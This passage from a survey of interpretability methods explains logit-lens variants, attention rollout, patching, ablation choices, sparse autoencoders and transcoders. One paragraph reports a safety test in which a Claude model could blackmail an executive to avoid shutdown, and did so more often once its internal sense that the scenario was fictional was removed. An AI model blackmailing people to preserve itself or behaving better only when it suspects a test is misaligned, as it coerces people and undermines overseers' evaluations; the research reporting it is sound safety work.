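where $\delta_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention output and $x$ is the stream it joins. If their norms are 20 and 80, attention gets 20% of the flow. The tool then divides this among earlier positions by the average attention of all heads in the layer. If half of that attention is on "Japan", 10% of the flow moves to the "Japan" position one layer down, where the split begins again. This supplies the part of the history that a graph of the last position leaves out.

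The calculation is crude, though. An attention output that cancels part of the stream gets as much flow as an equally long one that reinforces it. Averaging over heads also gives every head equal influence on where the flow goes, although Katz and Belinkov found that only a few heads shape the output. Users can instead weight the split by how similar the vectors' token distributions are.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the first wrong digit, the lens showed the correct "8" in an MLP output about four layers from the end. That MLP contributed 1.7% of the flow, and the other parts of its layer contributed at least 1.8% each. They suggest that the model had computed the right digit but that the signal was too weak to reach the output. A gap of 0.1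 percentage points in one example is little evidence for this.

The tool also lets users replace the component of a hidden state that points towards one token with a component for another. Putting "8" in place of "3" gave 432348313, which corrects the two swapped digits but adds an extra digit at the end. This shows that the output depends on the hidden state at that point. It is weak evidence about what caused the original mistake, since forcing in the right digit might fix the output whatever had gone wrong. Brunello and colleagues describe the feature as an aid to exploration rather than formal causal analysis.

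### Projecting gradients

During training, a model's prediction is compared with the correct token, and a backward pass calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. *Backward Lens* turns the logit lens on this process. The result for each weight matrix is a gradient, which for one MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has about 4.2 million entries. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, show that these are much simpler than they look. For a prompt of $n$ tokens,

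$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\top} \delta_i$$

where $L$ is the error, $x_i$ is the vector that entered the matrix at position $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal that came back to it. A prompt of eight tokens therefore produces a gradient made of at most eight pairs of vectors. In each pair, one vector is as wide as the residual stream, so the lens can project it. For the MLP's first matrix this is the input $x_i$, and for the second it is the error signal $\delta_i$.

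In their example, a model is trained to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The error signal starts at the output as a weighted sum of token embeddings. Each wrong token's weight is its predicted probability, and the weight of "Paris" is its probability minus one. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1%, the weight is −0.99, so "Paris" tends to appear at the bottom of the ranking. Training subtracts the gradient, so the update pushes the model towards "Paris".

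Katz and colleagues call the resulting change "imprint and shift". The update adds or subtracts copies of the MLP's input from neurons in the first matrix, which changes how strongly they respond to similar inputs. In the example, "team" is a top token for this input. The update also shifts the second matrix towards the embedding of "Paris". Their proof leaves out layer normalization. The method traces how a fact gets into the weights, so it complements the flow graph, which shows what the model does with its existing weights.

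### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Other successors transform the vector before the unembedding to make early layers readable. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a matrix and a constant vector for each layer that bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final prediction. It is in effect a probe that uses the model's own output as labels, so no person has to supply them. Katz and Belinkov chose not to use such lenses because they wanted to see intermediate guesses instead of a better forecast of the output. The trained maps also apply only to the stream between layers, while heads and neurons in the flow graph need labels too.

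Their concern about forecasting was justified. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested the lenses on prompts where a model must work out an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a question that leads from a color to Mars to "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly missed Mars. (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's depth.) In early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input.

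The paper proposes a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic presented in July 2026 along with a shorter account, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Suppose we change the stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final vectors at that position and all later ones will change as well, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

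$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, written as $D$ in the logit lens formula. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this formula reduces to the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token ranks highly if the vector tends to make the model output it at the current position or a later one. The averaging is meant to separate this general tendency from the vector's effect on a single prompt.

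Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered those concepts most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two sets. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output were not the ones that best revealed the intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out its work, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49.

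### Testing what the lens finds

The lens assigns each token a direction in the stream, so researchers can swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the vector. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Katz and Belinkov did not run this kind of test on their graph.

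As with probes, though, the lens may show information that the model does not use. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared under the lens whatever the task. When the model had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The swap evidently did not affect the information that kept the model writing in Spanish.

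Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how much of a probe's direction matters. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for the unspoken concept from average hidden states. They split its direction into a part that up to 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens directions at their original values. So most of what the probe detected had little direct effect on these answers.

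They interpret such results as evidence for a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a small store of information that many processes can read. Even without that analogy, the experiments support the narrower claim that a small part of the stream has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports and on some of its multi-step reasoning.

The lens could be useful for checking a model's behavior before release. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, it did so in 13. A keyword search of the model's answers would not have revealed that its behavior depended on these directions. But Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues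 warn against relying on the lens alone, because a well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass the directions the lens can read.

The lens also lacks directions for concepts longer than one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers its rankings are mostly noise, and the paper leaves open whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. A list of active words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. The averaging that makes the lens general discards the route information takes on any particular prompt, so the lens can find "spider" without showing which heads brought the information there from "spins webs".

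## Measuring influence across layers with attention maps and patching

The logit lens labels vectors one at a time. To link them across layers, researchers need to measure how much an early token or component affects a later one. They can multiply attention weights from layer to layer, or change an activation and measure how the output responds.

### Attention rollout

An attention map covers only one layer. If the last token reads mostly from "city" in layer 20, the vector at "city" may by then contain a lot of information from "Japan". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input tokens. They average the attention weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $A$, then average this with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each token's own vector past the attention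 part. Multiplying the results for all layers gives each input token's share of each final vector:

$$\hat{A}^{l} = 0.5\,A^{l} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

Take a prompt of two tokens and a model with two layers. The first token can attend only to itself. In both layers, the second token gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to itself:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.51 & 0.49 \end{pmatrix}$$

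The bottom row gives the first token a share of 0.51 in the second token's final vector. Of this, 0.30 arrives in the upper layer, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 arrives in the lower layer and then stays at the second position.

Abnar and Zuidema also treated the weights as pipe capacities and calculated the most that could flow from each input token. This method, attention flow, gives 0.6 and 0.7 in the example, so the values no longer add up to one.

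They tested rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes averaged 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for attention flow and 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger sentiment classifier, they compared the methods with gradients instead, and no correlation exceeded 0.14.

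Abnar and Zuidema tested a model in which every token could attend to every other. They warn that both methods favor tokens near the start in GPT-style models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With 12 layers instead of two, the first token's share in the example would rise to $1 - 0.7^{12}$, or about 99%, even with the same attention weights in each layer.

Rollout also leaves out the MLPs and the OV circuits, so it ignores what the heads copy. A head that attends to "Japan" but writes almost nothing counts as much as one that writes a long vector. The residual stream always gets half the weight, whatever the sizes of the vectors.

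### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replace attention weights with contributions to the residual stream. Holding the attention weights and normalization constant, they split each head's output into one vector for each position it reads from. They then score each of these vectors, the MLP output and the old stream by how close they are to the sum they join:

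$$\text{proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $z$ is one of the vectors, $y$ is the sum, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. An edge's importance is its proximity divided by the total for all vectors in the sum. If (3, 1) and (1, 1) add up to (4, 2), their proximities are 4 and 2, so they get two thirds and one third of the importance. A vector that points against the sum gets zero, whereas InTraVisTo would count its full length. The score could therefore miss a head that removes information.

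The algorithm builds the graph downwards from the final vector of the last token, keeping only edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, for example 0.04. It needs a single forward pass (one ordinary run of the model), so it can handle any text. Ferrando and Voita used it to collect statistics on Llama 2 7B. In almost every layer that had heads reading mainly from the previous token, those heads were by far the most important. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text. They also found that most layers add almost nothing to the first period in a text, and that the model then treats it like the marker at the start of the text when processing later tokens.

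Each MLP is still a single edge, which partly explains why MLPs tend to score higher than individual heads. The scores also measure only how a vector enters the residual stream. Later layers may not use what a highly ranked head wrote, and checking whether they do requires an intervention.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching is such an intervention, and the earlier test that replaced a "Japan" vector with one from a "France" prompt was an example. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, copies an activation from one run into the other and measures the change in a chosen score. Inserting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which activations the behavior needs, and inserting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it.

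*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) mapped the circuit that Katz and Belinkov later compared with their flow graph. The circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The score was the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated name ("John"). Across 100,000 such prompts, the score averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompts had the same structure but used three different names, so no name was repeated.

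Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. If patching a head in layer 7 lowers the score, the head may have affected the output directly or through any of several later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. They replaced the head's output only along direct paths to a chosen target, which could pass through the residual stream and MLPs but not through other attention heads. Everything after the target then ran as usual.

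They started with the logits as the target. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) caused a large drop in the score, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They next asked which heads affected the queries of the first three, then which affected those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Main heads | Where they read | Effect |
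|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Two | From the token after the first "John" to "John" | Record which name came before |
| Duplicate token heads | Two | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repetition |
| Induction heads | Two | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Send a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
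| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to the names | Lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name movers | Eight | Varied | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it is. Wang and colleagues tested this with activations from prompts in which only the position or only the name had changed. Changing the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads lowered the score at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

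Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the score fell by only 5%. The backup heads had done little or nothing to move "Mary" to the output before the removal, but they took over afterwards, which is self-repair at the level of a whole class of heads.

To check the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average output on the corrupted prompts. The score fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so a circuit can score well with parts missing. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the model, then compares their scores. The scores stayed close when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

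The circuit led to a testable prediction. If the model identifies "Mary" by detecting that "John" is repeated, repeating "Mary" too should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLPs intact while studying the circuit, although removing all of them after the first layer made the task impossible for the model.

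### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each patching experiment by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies clean and corrupted prompts, a threshold $\tau$ and a graph of the model, in which the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs. The algorithm then does the following:

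1. It visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, it takes one incoming edge at a time and replaces what flows along that edge with its value from the corrupted run.
3. It measures how far the predictions are from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than $\tau$, the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the algorithm puts it back.

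Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. An edge is removed if its removal raises the divergence to 0.054, but kept if its removal raises the divergence to 0.080. Each edge is tested with the previously removed edges still missing, so the order of testing can matter, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it did.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand. These edges included every type of component in the known circuit.

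The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers when it optimized the logit difference, presumably because removing a head that lowers the score looks like an improvement. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. The reference circuits may themselves miss edges or include unnecessary ones.

Ferrando and Voita report that ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge, which takes about 8 minutes for 50 indirect-object prompts on a single GPU. Their method, information flow routes, took 5 seconds and found largely the same heads, along with some general-purpose ones. Subtracting the importance scores for the corrupted prompts removed the general-purpose heads.

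### Attribution patching

Testing every component separately soon becomes impossible in larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If patching would change an activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and $M$ is the score, then

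$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \delta^{\top}\,\nabla_a M$$

Here $\nabla_a M$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. If an activation would rise by 3 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. The method needs two forward passes to get the differences and one backward pass to get all the gradients.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and kept those with the largest estimates. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched the reference circuits better than ACDC's did. The estimates were poor, though. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. A rough ranking was apparently enough for picking edges. Syed and colleagues recommend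 running attribution patching first, then ACDC on the edges that remain.

The approximation also fails completely if the score is the KL divergence from the unpatched model. That divergence is zero before patching and cannot go lower, so every gradient is zero.

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the method misses important components. One is when attention is saturated. Suppose a head's attention is split between two positions, and the first position's score is higher by 8. The first position then gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes in the scores barely affect that share. A patch that changes the gap from 8 to −1 lowers the share by 73 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.3 points. To fix this, they propose recomputing the softmax for each patched query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the model.

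The other problem is cancellation. If a head raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. If the method overestimates the reduction by 10%, it gets −0.99 instead of −0.90, and the estimated total effect drops to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking gradients through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. They recommend using the results to shortlist components, then confirming the top ones with real patching.

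Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear steps further downstream. They add the next term of the expansion,

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \delta^{\top}\nabla_a M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score and so reflects how the gradient itself changes. The size of the second term relative to the first serves as a warning. If the first estimate is 0.4 and the correction is −0.3, the ratio is 0.75 and the estimate is not trustworthy. A correction based only on the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction at all.

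One correction may not be enough for a large patch. In the saturated attention example, it raises the predicted drop from 0.003 to only 0.017, when the true drop is 0.73, because the curve is almost flat at the starting point too. Zhang and Wang also split the patch into several steps and recalculated both terms at each. With five steps, the prediction in the example becomes 0.77. In their experiments, five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over points between the two activations, would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale.

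### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The 87% score of the indirect-object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues removed, or ablated, everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main methods, which replace an activation with zero, its average over some set of prompts, its value on a corrupted prompt (resampling), or a constant chosen to do the least damage. Researchers can also add noise to the input embeddings. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may disrupt later layers if the component never outputs zero in normal use.

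In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had described connections between particular heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit alone favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

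The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, respectively. Comparing the averages gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit reproduces the model's average behavior better than its behavior on many individual prompts.

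These differences can affect which circuit an algorithm finds. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of a given length. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting the edge to zero breaks the program. ACDC had failed to recover the "true" circuit because its designers defined that circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered it perfectly.

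They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For the indirect-object prompts, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs, including whatever leads it to predict a name. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts with other names keeps the information that a name comes next, and so isolates the choice between names.

The choice of corrupted prompt can also affect which heads a patching experiment finds. In the task about years, the original study replaced the starting year with one ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads stayed important after this change, which makes sense because the model still has to find a number above 1. When the replacement year ended in 00, the heads specific to the comparison became less important. A patching experiment that uses 01 could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

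More recent results also depend on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits do slightly better on the group of inputs an algorithm used to find them than on other groups. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled values rather than to specialized mechanisms.

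### Benchmarks and newer search methods

Common benchmarks make methods easier to compare. *MIB* (2025) has public leaderboards and a private test set, and its circuit track scores a method over a range of circuit sizes instead of at a single threshold. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a competition based on MIB, and so did discarding components with unstable contributions.

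*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that prunes the graph of GPT-2 small for twelve behaviors. The policy also works on a behavior it was not trained on. Instead of replacing the other components' values with one average, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks mathematically that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance for every value those components could take over a continuous range of inputs.

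A high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for a circuit in GPT-2 using an equal mix of indirect-object prompts and prompts for a second task. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Circuits of the same size found for each task separately had scored 0.63 and 0.60 on their own prompts, but 0.24 and −0.47 on each other's. If a researcher unknowingly mixes two kinds of prompt, the search can return one circuit that scores well on both.

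### Locating a component without knowing what it represents

Successful patches can also be misleading. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites two earlier findings on this. Hase and colleagues found that the layer where patching locates a fact is not a good guide to the layer where editing the fact works best. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a few directions of a vector can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

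Even a correct patching result doesn't show what a component represents. Path patching showed that head 9.9 matters for "Mary". To learn that it copies names, Wang and colleagues studied its attention pattern and applied its OV circuit to a range of names. They could design prompts to test the S-inhibition heads only after forming a hypothesis about position. Probing has the opposite limitation. It might have detected the position of the first "John" in the vector at the last token, but it would not have identified the heads that put it there.

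MLPs are even harder to interpret. In the circuit for comparing years, late MLPs appear to do the comparison, but each one is a single node containing 3,072 neurons. The graph doesn't show which neurons respond to "17", or what else those neurons respond to.

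## Sparse features and transcoders as units of analysis

Splitting an MLP node into its 3,072 neurons would give a finer graph, but polysemantic neurons would make its edges hard to interpret. To address polysemanticity, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained language models so that few neurons were active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts the next token perfectly there and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Most later work leaves the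 language model unchanged and learns new units from its activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reproduce vectors from the language model, using only a few active units at a time:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number per unit from the vector $x$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed direction and adds the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each unit is a feature. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it represents.

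Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4). Two features that point along the axes can reproduce it with activities of 3 and 4, a total of 7. One feature that points along (0.6, 0.8) can reproduce it with an activity of 5. The penalty is lower for the single feature, so a direction that occurs often tends to get its own feature. The decoder directions have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

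An SAE usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions, in line with the superposition hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model whose MLP has 512 neurons. During training, they periodically reset features that had stopped responding to anything, so that these features matched vectors that the SAE reproduced badly.

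A researcher who trains a probe chooses the property in advance, whereas an SAE produces features that she labels afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which each one is most active. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to probe for, but the language model doesn't necessarily use them. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description. They also looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them.

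### Circuits of SAE features

To connect features across layers, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream vector of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. The reconstructions missed between 1% and 15% of the variance, so Marks and colleagues kept what was missing as an error node:

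$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error. The sum is exact, so they could treat the features and errors as parts of the model and estimate how much patching each one would change the output. Attribution patching underestimated the effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept the nodes with the largest effects, then selected edges in a similar way.

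Marks and colleagues mainly tested subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and measured what share of the model's preference for the right verb remained, counting the preference with everything replaced as zero. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few of the feature nodes eliminated the behavior, while getting the same effect with neurons required removing hundreds.

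The comparison favors features somewhat, because one error node can hold an entire vector of unexplained information. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the model performed much worse. They also scored circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because components in the earliest layers tend to handle specific words that might not appear in the test sentences.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" labels every node of a circuit for one type of sentence by hand, which required limiting the circuit to 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of a clause such as "that the managers like" and help carry the subject's number to that position. The circuit is easy to follow, but it recovers only 21% of the model's performance.

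Marks and colleagues also used features to repair a classifier. They trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M's hidden states to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. A circuit for its decisions contained 67 features, and a person who read through them judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. The table shows the effect of removing those 55 features, measured on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. An ideal classifier would predict gender no better than chance, or 50%.

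| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

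Nobody could do the same with neurons, because almost none of them were interpretable. Even when the balanced data guided the choice of neurons, the repair was much less effective than with features. The successful repair is stronger evidence for the features than their readability, because the human labels correctly predicted how the classifier would behave on people unlike those in its training data.

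The method also works without a task chosen in advance. Marks and colleagues grouped similar contexts automatically and found circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model predicts the next item in a sequence, such as "4" when the text has "A3" and later a second "A". The circuit for this group combined features for counting upwards with features that recognize the repeated "A" and copy information from the "3". Marks and colleagues say that evaluating such circuits is an open problem.

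### What happens between two SAE features

One SAE can describe the vector that enters an MLP and another can describe the vector that leaves it, but neither describes the computation in between. The directions that SAEs find are usually spread over many neurons. To explain how a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher would have to follow the effect through all of those neurons and their nonlinear functions.

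Gradients and patching avoid this by measuring the effect on a particular prompt, but the effect can differ on another prompt. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the input of a neuron that outputs its total input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The feature has no effect on the output if the neuron's other inputs add up to −2, but raises it by 1 if they add up to 3. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. Patching on that input cannot show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do. Averaging over many inputs measures the connection's general importance but not its importance on any single input.

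### How transcoders replace the MLP

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. Once the transcoder takes the MLP's place, the contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer at the same token is

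$$z_i\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of the earlier feature and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of the later one. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.4 and the earlier feature has an activity of 3, the contribution is 1.2. On a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive, the contribution is zero and the connection is still 0.4. (The formula leaves out normalization.)

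Like the MLP, the transcoder contains a nonlinear function. It solves the problem because it is sparse, as Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. One can calculate fixed connections between the MLP's own neurons in the same way, but those neurons each mean several things. Transcoder features are more often interpretable, and only a few are active at a time.

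With the attention weights held fixed, a researcher can also calculate connections that pass through a head's OV circuit. Ge and colleagues used this to study a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. They combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the embeddings and attention outputs. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket supplied 104% of the studied feature's activity at "1" and 314% at "3". These shares exceed 100% because other contributions were negative, the largest coming from a feature for the closing bracket. On average, 84% of the opening bracket's contribution went through a single head in layer 1.

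To compare the interpretability of transcoder and SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 of each from Pythia-410M and examined them without knowing which was which. They found 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, and only one transcoder feature and four SAE features clearly uninterpretable. The difference is too small to matter much. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing an MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction raised the language model's loss no more than replacing it with an SAE reconstruction did at similar sparsity. However, they had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs.

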